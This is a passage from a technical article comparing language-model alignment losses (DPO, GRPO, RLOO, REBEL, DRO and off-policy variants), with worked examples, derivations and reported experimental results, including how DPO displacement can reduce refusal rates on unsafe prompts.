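| 1 | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.302 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

B's probability rises slightly at first, then falls almost to zero while the loss keeps improving. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the same pattern for DPO, with the winner's log-probability rising slowly and then declining while the loser's falls throughout. Less consistent preferences make this drop smaller but don't prevent it. If people prefer B 73.1% of the time, training stops at $m = 1$, where B is still less likely than at the start. This displacement is benign here because C has the highest reward, but the numbers would be the same if C were a harmful answer.

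Razin and colleagues trace the effect in language models to the same kind of sharing. A token's score is the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that the network computes from the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors have in common, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

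For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the winner's sum. They tested it by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, each drawn from a different part of the score range. The winners' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, an earlier candidate, did not predict displacement.

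Displacement did the most harm in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and labelled refusals as preferable. The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model was used to choose the preferred one. Training on these pairs with DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had generated its own pairs, so the drop cannot be due to training on responses from another source.

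### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest fix, used in several DPO variants including CPO and RPO, is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss. The winner's weight becomes $\beta\sigma(-m) + \lambda$, while the loser's stays the same. In the one-parameter model with $\lambda = 1$, training then stops at $m = 0.58$ even if B always wins. B's probability is then 0.40, the same as before training, so the term only keeps it from falling.

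The SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement there may usually be benign.

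Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A and B, that objective's optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.025, 0.054 and 0.921. B's margin over A is still 1, as it is under $\pi^*$, so DPO's loss is the same for both, although $\pi^*$ gives B a probability of 0.467.

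Each response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t \log t$ to the KL divergence, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The full divergence is still lowest at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. But a penalty on the compared responses alone is lowest when each has about 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, their probabilities fall at least that far whenever some response outside the data has a reward at least as high.

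Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The loss is the same as DPO's, but with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$ for each response, so the coefficient grows when a winner's probability falls. Under the new penalty, the optimal policy is no longer $\pi^*$. Pipano and colleagues prove that a minimum at $t = 1$ or above is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

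They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the winners that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, 4.21% did. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model, and the trained models won these percentages:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
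| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its win rate was 51%, so four epochs of training hardly improved the summaries. Both methods used $\beta = 0.01$, which is a standard choice for DPO. Pipano and colleagues did not tune it for SquaredPO.

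## Whether GRPO and RLOO are forms of DPO

DPO raises the log-likelihood of one response and lowers that of another. GRPO and RLOO do much the same when the responses in a group have different rewards, giving positive weights to those above the group's average and negative weights to those below it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is secretly DPO. Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves that the two are different. These results are compatible because the first concerns the direction of an update and the second how much each pair of responses counts.

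### Right answers minus wrong answers

Wu and colleagues start from right-or-wrong rewards. If a share $\hat{p}$ of a group's responses is right, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ and each wrong one a weight of $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$. With 4 right answers out of 16, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. The right answers make up a quarter of the group and the wrong ones three quarters, so both sides contribute 0.433 in total. Leaving out clipping, length averaging and the KL penalty, the update is

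$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\;\big(\bar{g}_+ - \bar{g}_-\big)$$

where $\bar{g}_+$ and $\bar{g}_-$ are the averages of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the group's right and wrong answers.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the same form and expands it into a sum over all right–wrong pairs in the group, with one weight shared by every pair. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the DPO gradient. Both consist of terms $\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)$ with positive weights.

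Wu and colleagues call any loss with this structure contrastive, whatever its coefficients. This definition is broad enough to include RLOO, which has the factor $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ in place of the square root, and REINFORCE with any baseline between 0 and 1. The coefficients determine where training stops, so two contrastive losses can have different optima.

GRPO is usually said to need large groups because it uses the group mean to estimate the expected reward. Wu and colleagues propose that the wrong answers' gradient acts as a control variate, a quantity that shares some of an estimate's noise, so that subtracting it cancels the shared noise. They prove that the subtraction can reduce the variance if the gradients of right and wrong answers are positively correlated, and argue that they are because the answers share a prompt.

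This step is weak because GRPO samples the responses to a prompt independently, so for a given prompt the covariance is zero. Differences between prompts give no reason to expect a positive correlation either, since the identity $p\nabla_+ + (1-p)\nabla_- = 0$ means that the two average gradients point in opposite directions on every prompt. The usual account does not depend on such a correlation. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that as groups grow, the leave-one-out gradient becomes as accurate as one that uses the exact expected reward as its baseline.

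### GRPO with groups of two

If the group is only used to estimate two averages, one right answer and one wrong answer should be enough. Wu and colleagues test this with 2-GRPO, which samples two responses per prompt. When one is right and the other wrong, the right response gets a weight of 1 and the wrong one gets −1. Any other pair contributes nothing.

They trained three models on mathematics questions from the MATH dataset or a subset of DAPO-Math-17k. The table gives accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per question.

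| Model and training data | Untrained | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training hours (2 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

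Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO, which uses groups of two responses, kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. Part of that performance existed before training, so the share of the improvement is lower but still good: groups of two achieved about 94% of the gain in average accuracy that groups of sixteen did.

The two versions differed in more than group size. Both made ten passes through about 7,500 questions with 512 responses in each batch, but those responses came from 256 prompts for 2-GRPO and 32 for the other version. The 2-GRPO runs therefore took an eighth as many steps, and they used eight times the learning rate.

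Wu and colleagues also argue that gradient noise depends on the number of responses in the batch, whatever the group size. Their proof treats the responses as independent terms, but the weights within a group depend on one another. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, work out the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient for a batch of $N$ responses in groups of $K$:

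$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 K + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{K-1}\Big), \qquad K_{\text{best}} = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, while $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from the randomness of responses to the same prompt. Larger groups mean fewer prompts, which raises the first term and lowers the last. Gong and colleagues estimated these quantities from the last four blocks of Qwen models. Their estimates put the best group size at about 18 for GSM8K and 23.5 for DAPO-Math-17k. On both datasets, the estimated error with groups of two is about 1.75 times the error with groups of sixteen. On a synthetic task of converting numbers between bases, the best size is only 3.6, and groups of two did better than groups of sixteen.

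The success of 2-GRPO therefore suggests that training on these mathematics questions tolerates a good deal of extra noise, but it does not show that group size has no effect on the noise.

Group size also changes the objective. With groups of two, the average coefficient on $\nabla_+ - \nabla_-$ is $p(1-p)$, which makes the update an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the success rate. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO with two responses is the same as RLOO with two responses. Larger groups bring GRPO's coefficient closer to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With groups of two, a question that the model solves 1% of the time gets 1/25 of the weight of one it solves half the time. With groups of sixteen, it gets 1/13. Wu and colleagues note this difference in scaling and regard it as a design choice.

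Wu and colleagues also found 2-GRPO effective on geometry problems with images and on code generation. A program can check the answers in all of these tasks, and none uses human preferences or a learned reward model. They leave continuous rewards to future work.

### The same pair under each method

Graded rewards separate the methods. Take two responses with rewards $r_w > r_l$. RLOO gives them weights of $\pm(r_w - r_l)$. GRPO subtracts the midpoint and divides by the standard deviation, which for two responses is half the gap, so its weights are always ±1. Averaging over the two responses halves both. Each method then moves the policy along $\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)$, as DPO does, with these coefficients at $\beta = 1$:

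| Method | Coefficient | Gap 2, $m=0$ | Gap 2, $m=2$ | Gap 0.1, $m=0$ | Gap 0.1, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no KL penalty | $(r_w - r_l)/2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RLOO, penalty in the reward | $(r_w - r_l - m)/2$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| GRPO | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO, $y_w$ chosen | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| DPO, average over labels | $\beta[\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \sigma(m)]$ | 0.38 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.36 |

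The margin $m$ is the difference in implicit reward, which is zero at the start of training. The GRPO row leaves out the KL penalty and length averaging. If the responses differ in length, length averaging would move the update away from the common direction.

DPO's labels show the size of the reward gap only when many of them are averaged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and 52% of the time when it is 0.1. The last row of the table gives DPO's coefficient averaged over labels under this model. The average is zero when the margin equals the reward gap, and so is RLOO's coefficient when the reward includes the KL penalty. In this respect RLOO is closer to DPO than GRPO is, although RLOO uses numerical rewards and DPO uses choices.

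Zhou and colleagues show that the likeness is not special to groups of two. For any group size, the RLOO gradient is the average over all pairs of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_i) - \nabla \log \pi(y_j)\big]$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with two responses, GRPO's advantage is the sign of $r_i - r_j$, so the size of the reward gap has no effect. The reward part of the objective then becomes the probability that a response beats one from the sampling policy. They relate this to Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game between two policies, each optimized to win comparisons against the other.

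This shifts the optimum in the three-response example. With GRPO's own KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on groups of two (2-GRPO) settles at probabilities of 0.293, 0.391 and 0.316 for A, B and C, compared with 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318 under $\pi^*$. If every reward were ten times as large, $\pi^*$ would give C a probability above 99.9%. The 2-GRPO policy would not change, because C would still have a higher reward than B, and B a higher reward than A.

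The methods also differ when rewards are noisy. Suppose one response always scores 10, while another's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The second response wins 46% of comparisons. RLOO's average coefficient in favour of the first response is 5, regardless of the standard deviation. The average coefficient for 2-GRPO is 0.04, and DPO trained on these comparisons would stop at a margin of 0.16.

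de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, tested a similar case with simple choices between options. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It kept finding the better option as long as they lowered the learning rate as the noise grew, whereas DPO drifted towards choosing at random. They derive both methods from one probabilistic framework and still classify them differently: GRPO is neutral towards noise in the reward, and DPO is not.

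The methods also slow down for different reasons. DPO keeps training on the same stored pairs, and its coefficient shrinks as the margin grows. 2-GRPO's coefficient stays at one half, but mixed pairs become rarer as the policy stops producing the worse response. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and let $\beta = 1$. Multiplying 2-GRPO's coefficient by the chance of drawing a mixed pair gives $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. At $m = 4$, this product and DPO's coefficient are both about 0.02. At $m = -4$, the product is still about 0.02 but DPO's coefficient is 0.98, because 2-GRPO can only learn from the better response when it samples it, which it rarely does.

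### Gaikwad's test

Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, either reduces a preference loss to a standard form or produces a counterexample showing that no reduction exists. A method is reducible if it meets three conditions. The margin between two responses must be a difference of two scores, each belonging to one response. Every pair on a prompt must have the same weight. Any further function that the method applies to the margin must be strictly monotone.

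Gaikwad classifies 33 methods this way:

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Share another form | SimPO and ORPO |
| Share another form | IPO and IPO-MD |
| A form of their own | 11 methods, including CPO and RRHF |
| Weight depends on the group | GRPO, RLOO |
| Weight depends on the pair | KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Outside the framework | PPO, ReMax, RTO |

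The counterexample for GRPO has four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In the group {a, b}, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the advantages are 1 and −1, so the margin between $a$ and $b$ is 2. In the group of all four, the standard deviation is 0.438 and the margin falls to 0.4/0.438 = 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) Under DPO, the margin between two responses does not depend on which other responses are present.

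These two groups differ in size as well as in membership. Groups of three separate the two effects, and the same calculation for RLOO tests the verdict on that method:

| Group | GRPO margin between $a$ and $b$ | RLOO margin between $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| {a, b, c} | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| {a, b, d} | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Replacing $c$ with $d$ changes GRPO's margin from 1.39 to 0.80, so Gaikwad's conclusion about GRPO holds at a fixed group size too. RLOO's margin stays at 0.60, because the group mean cancels in the difference between two advantages:

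$$A_a - A_b = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_a - r_b)$$

The only dependence is on the group size, which practitioners normally fix for a whole training run. That dependence disappears if the baseline is the mean of the full group. Therefore, by the test that Gaikwad applies to GRPO, RLOO should count as reducible at a fixed group size.

That would not make RLOO a form of DPO. The margins in the table are differences in reward, which stay fixed during training, while DPO's margin is a difference in implicit reward, which changes with the policy.

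### What each paper means by "the same"

Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they rank responses in the same order and lead to the same best decisions. Methods that are equivalent in this sense can have different gradients, learn at different speeds and end at different parameter values. Ranking alone is a loose standard because two policies can rank responses identically but give them different probabilities. In the three-response example, IPO's optimum and $\pi^*$ both give C the highest implicit reward and A the lowest, but C's probability is 0.131 under one and 0.318 under the other. Opal distinguishes IPO from DPO because its standard form also includes the loss function.

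Even methods that Opal groups together can lead to different policies. cDPO is a version of DPO that assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10% and one response always wins, cDPO stops at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas DPO's margin grows without limit.

Wu and colleagues compare gradients, which Gaikwad's definition excludes. Their main experiment uses groups of two, the only group size at which his counterexample cannot occur, because the group contains no other responses that could change the pair's weight. 2-GRPO passes his test with right-or-wrong rewards but fails with graded rewards, for a different reason. With graded rewards, A can beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each by a margin of 2. If margins were differences in score, A would have to beat C by 4.

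DPO and GRPO share pair directions, but their overall updates can point in different directions because they can give the pairs different positive weights. Suppose a group contains three answers, of which B and C are right and A is wrong. GRPO gives equal weight to B over A and C over A. If the policy's margin is 4 on the first pair and −4 on the second, DPO's weights at $\beta = 1$ are 0.02 and 0.98, so nearly all of its update raises C relative to A. This is a counterexample to Truong and colleagues' argument that DPO, which avoids GRPO's repeated sampling, keeps its direction of optimisation because the pair directions are the same.

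Their own experiments give little support for treating the two as interchangeable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with tools such as web search. In the DPO runs, the current policy made four attempts at each question, and the best and worst formed the pair, so this version still needed fresh samples. The table compares DPO on whole attempts with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for multi-step tasks.

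| Benchmark | DPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (search) | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| 2Wiki (search) | 61.5 | 77.2 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 40.0 |

Truong and colleagues beat Flow-GRPO on all four benchmarks only after they added comparisons between individual steps and gave difficult pairs more weight. The DPO runs used two of the four attempts and favoured attempts with fewer steps and tool calls, so the gap does not measure the effect of the coefficients alone.

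## Regression on rewards and training on old samples

DPO works from choices because preference data contain nothing else. With a reward model or an answer checker, every response also has a number, and a loss can fit the policy to that number. At the optimal policy, one equation holds for every response the reference policy can produce:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = V^*(x)$$

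The left-hand side is the penalised reward $R$ that RLOO uses in its weights. In the three-response example, it equals 0.844 for A, B and C. Squaring the difference between the two sides gives a loss that is zero at $\pi^*$ wherever the responses came from. This makes regression attractive for training on old samples.

### What each loss needs to know

Su and colleagues sort alignment losses into four levels, according to whether they compare distributions, rewards, reward differences or preferences. Each level requires less information than the one before. The table shows the target for a loss at each level in the example at $\beta = 1$.

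| Level | What the loss needs | Targets in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | $\pi^*$ itself, or fresh samples with rewards | 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318 for A, B and C |
| Rewards | A reward for each response, and $V^*$ | −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156 |
| Reward differences | Rewards for two responses | 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B, 2 for C over A |
| Preferences | Which of two responses won | 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881 |

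Su and colleagues put PPO at the first level, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) at the second and DPO at the fourth. They put IPO at the third because it is also a squared loss on a margin, though its target margin is fixed at one half regardless of the rewards.

They prove that the losses at all four levels share the same optimal policy. For most of the losses, the proof assumes that the loss is averaged over the current policy's own samples. The squared losses don't need this assumption, as long as the sampling policy can produce every response.

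Estimating a reward difference takes far more data with preference labels than with exact rewards. For two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, people choose the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 labels before the 95% margin of error excludes an even split. A single pair of exact rewards gives the difference directly. If those rewards come from a reward model trained on human labels, many labels were already needed to train it, but an answer checker doesn't need them.

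### Fitting the reward

At the second level the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(r - V - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $V$ stands in for the unknown soft value.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed DRO for datasets with a single scored response to each prompt. Such data contain no pairs to compare and no group to average over, so the practical version, DRO-V, trains a second network to predict $V$ alongside the policy. For a given policy, the best $V$ for each prompt is the average of $R$ on that prompt, which the network has to estimate from similar prompts because it sees only one response to each. The loss reaches zero only when the policy is $\pi^*$ and $V$ is $V^*$.

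A*-PO, from Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, replaces the network with an estimate from $G$ responses sampled from the reference policy:

$$\hat{V} = \beta \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Training then needs only one response per prompt from the current policy and uses no critic or clipping. The estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of a small-sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. In the example, the true value is 0.844, but the estimate averages 0.60 with one sample and 0.70 with two.

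How much an error in $V$ matters depends on where the responses come from. The gradient of the loss, with the samples held fixed, is

$$-2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(R - V)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big]$$

so $V$ acts as a baseline. On fresh samples a wrong baseline leaves the expected gradient alone. On stored samples it moves the optimum. Suppose the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $V$ is the mean reward, 0.6. The minimum of the loss in the example is then at probabilities of 0.252, 0.486 and 0.261, so C gets noticeably less than its 0.318 under $\pi^*$.

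The developers of the Kimi language models make this substitution in their method, online policy mirror descent, as Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large, because $V^*$ approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ grows.

### Fitting reward differences

Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes the soft value, as in the derivation of DPO. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, build their algorithm on this step. Each round starts from the current policy $\pi_t$, samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt, and minimises

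$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

The first two terms are DPO's margin, with $\pi_t$ as the reference. REBEL uses the true reward difference as its target for every pair, whereas DPO needs many labels before its average gradient vanishes at that difference. REBEL needs neither a critic nor clipping, and it beat PPO and DPO in the original summarisation tests.

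As in reward-weighted regression, repeated rounds drift towards always answering C, unless the reward itself contains a penalty for leaving the original model.

Noise in the rewards affects a squared loss differently from DPO's logistic loss. Suppose again that one response always scores 10 and another averages 0 with a standard deviation of 100. With $\beta = 1$, REBEL's margin converges to the average difference, 10, while the margin of DPO trained on comparisons of these scores converges to 0.16.

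The squared loss also keeps the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of DPO's loss is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so large differences in reward are hard to pin down. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, use this to prove tighter error bounds for REBEL than for DPO when both must withstand a shift in people's preferences. Their proofs assume rewards that are linear in known features. (Their robust method is also abbreviated DRO, but it has nothing to do with Direct Reward Optimisation.)

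Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for REBEL that does not require a perfect fit. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the regression on its own training distribution. With a suitable step size, one of the policies from $T$ rounds falls short of any comparison policy by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\epsilon}, \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

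where $\mu$ is the source of the second response in each pair. With $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the example, $C$ is 3.2 for a comparison with $\pi^*$ and 10 for a comparison with always answering C. For long texts the ratio can be astronomically large, and then the bound promises nothing.

### The gradient of the regression

REBEL looks like a different kind of algorithm from RLOO, but the two have nearly the same gradient. Take $K$ responses to one prompt and write $a_i = r_i - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for the penalised reward of response $i$, where $\pi_0$ is whichever policy the loss regularises towards. Since $\nabla a_i = -\beta \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$, the squared loss over all pairs has the gradient

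$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{i<j} (a_i - a_j)^2 = -2\beta \sum_{i<j} (a_i - a_j)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_j)\big]$$

In the sum over pairs, $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ appears once for every other response, each time multiplied by $a_i - a_j$. Those differences add up to $K(a_i - \bar{a})$, which leaves

$$-2\beta K \sum_{i=1}^{K} (a_i - \bar{a})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i)$$

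At $\pi = \pi_0$ every log-ratio is zero, so $a_i = r_i$. A gradient step on the regression then moves the policy along $\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}) \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$, which is RLOO's direction. For the group {A, B, C} the weights are proportional to −1, 0 and 1. The two directions also match away from $\pi_0$, as long as RLOO includes the KL penalty in its reward and recomputes it at every step.

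The derivation does not assume that the responses come from any particular policy. The usual argument for RLOO needs samples from the current policy because it estimates an average over that policy. Here the same update is a step towards satisfying a set of equations that apply to any responses. Yao and colleagues base their claim that RLOO-style updates are off-policy by nature on this. In their account, each update takes a single step on a regression regularised towards the current policy, and the next update resets $\pi_0$.

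Even if one regression step moves the policy in the right direction, repeated steps may not lead to a good policy. Suppose that all the data in the example come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and that $\pi_0$ resets after every step, so no penalty builds up. The average push on the scores of A, B and C is −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14, and it stays constant because the data never change. B's score grows faster than C's, so the policy ends up always answering B, for a reward of 1 when 2 was available. Yao and colleagues give a similar counterexample with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. If $\pi_0$ stays at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, the penalty builds up, the push fades and training stops at $\pi^*$.

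### Clipping and importance weights

Yao and colleagues therefore propose limiting how far the policy moves on each batch and choosing or reweighting the data. GRPO already limits movement by clipping, but researchers often credit its probability ratio $\rho_t$ with making it work on stale data. To test which part matters, Yao and colleagues kept the clipping mask and removed the ratio.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on GSM8K with samples of varying staleness. With a clipping range of 0.2, the versions with and without the ratio performed almost identically to each other and to GRPO. Plain REINFORCE, which uses neither the ratio nor clipping, collapsed.

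That result alone is not surprising, because a range of 0.2 keeps most ratios close to 1, so multiplying by them changes little. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It left out the ratio and widened the permitted range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0. Training became faster and stayed stable in every setting except the hardest, in which all the data came from the initial model. If C were a single token, the wider range would let its probability rise from 0.1 to 0.318 in two batches instead of seven. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to use tools showed a similar pattern.

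Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing clipping made no difference, but their samples were nearly on-policy, so clipping rarely took effect. The two findings are therefore compatible.

The regression view also gives a rule for discarding data. If each response has a weight $w_i$ and each pair's squared error is weighted by $w_i w_j$, the baseline in the gradient becomes the weighted mean reward. Dropping A from the group {A, B, C} sets its weight to 0, so the baseline for B and C should be their own average of 1.5, not the original average of 1.

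In another experiment from the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned higher rewards on mathematics when high-reward responses were given more weight than when it was trained with GRPO, at a similar distance from the initial model. In all these tests, the old data came from earlier versions of the model, which is a milder case than training on data from people or other models.

### Which updates leave the optimal policy in place

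Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask a more precise question: which updates on old data would leave the optimal policy alone if training ever reached it? They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

with a weight $\omega$ for each whole response and a baseline $b$ for each prompt. An update is consistent if it is zero at $\pi^*$. They prove that only two kinds can be.

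With a KL penalty, the proof is short when the response counts as one action. At $\pi^*$ every response has the same penalised reward, $V^*$, so the update becomes

$$(V^* - b)\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\omega(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^*(y \mid x)\big]$$

This product is zero if $b = V^*$. Otherwise the average must be zero. For a policy with a free score for each response, this happens only if $\omega$ is proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$, which reweights samples from $\mu$ to match the distribution $\pi^*$.

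Without a KL penalty, no baseline can make the update leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the example, that policy would always answer C, but the data would still contain A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, and no single baseline equals both. The update can leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the weights are zero for responses that policy never gives, as $\pi^*/\mu$ is.

Cao and colleagues rule out importance weights for long texts because of their variance. The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. Suppose each ratio is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The mean weight is then 1 for any length, but the mean squared weight is $1.01^T$ for $T$ tokens, so the effective sample size is 37% of the data at 100 tokens and about one part in 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. PPO and GRPO avoid this growth in variance by weighting each token with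 its own ratio, but that no longer recovers the true gradient. The theorem doesn't cover such updates because they have no single weight per response.

We can choose a suitable baseline without computing $V^*$, because the theorem requires the baseline to equal $V^*$ only at the optimum. The average of $R$ over the stored responses meets this requirement, since at $\pi^*$ every response has $R = V^*$. So RLOO with the penalty in the reward and the group mean as its baseline is consistent on old data.

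The average raw reward does not work as a baseline. With samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a baseline of 0.6, all three responses have an advantage of 0.244 at $\pi^*$, and the update changes the scores of A, B and C by 0.07, −0.02 and −0.05, which moves the policy back towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Cao and colleagues also show that the update with the group mean is gradient descent on the variance of $R$ across the stored responses. This variance equals the pairwise loss up to a constant factor, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. It is also DRO's loss when $V$ takes its best value for the current policy. Losses that fit rewards therefore coincide with losses that fit reward differences when the soft value is a free parameter for each prompt.

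Consistency is weaker than having an unbiased gradient. Suppose the policy is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the data come from a sampling policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The consistent update changes their scores by −0.28, −0.08 and 0.36. The true gradient is −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14, so the update lowers B's score when the true gradient would raise it. Both methods still reach $\pi^*$ in this example, but stopping early may give a noticeably different policy.

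The theorem assumes that every token choice can be adjusted independently, which is not possible in a real network. The argument for the group mean also assumes that the text so far determines what comes next. If a model calls a tool with random output, $R$ is no longer the same on every path at the optimum, and the update generally moves the policy away from that optimum.

### Lowering the baseline

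Cao and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the variance on a finite dataset falls short of $\pi^*$ by an amount that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of prompts. The proof requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce, not just the optimal one. Otherwise a policy could fit the stored responses while putting its probability on responses missing from the data. A small change to the baseline weakens this requirement.

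Asymmetric REINFORCE, from Arnal and colleagues (2025), subtracts a constant $\delta$ from the baseline. On fresh samples this would change only the noise. On stored samples it adds

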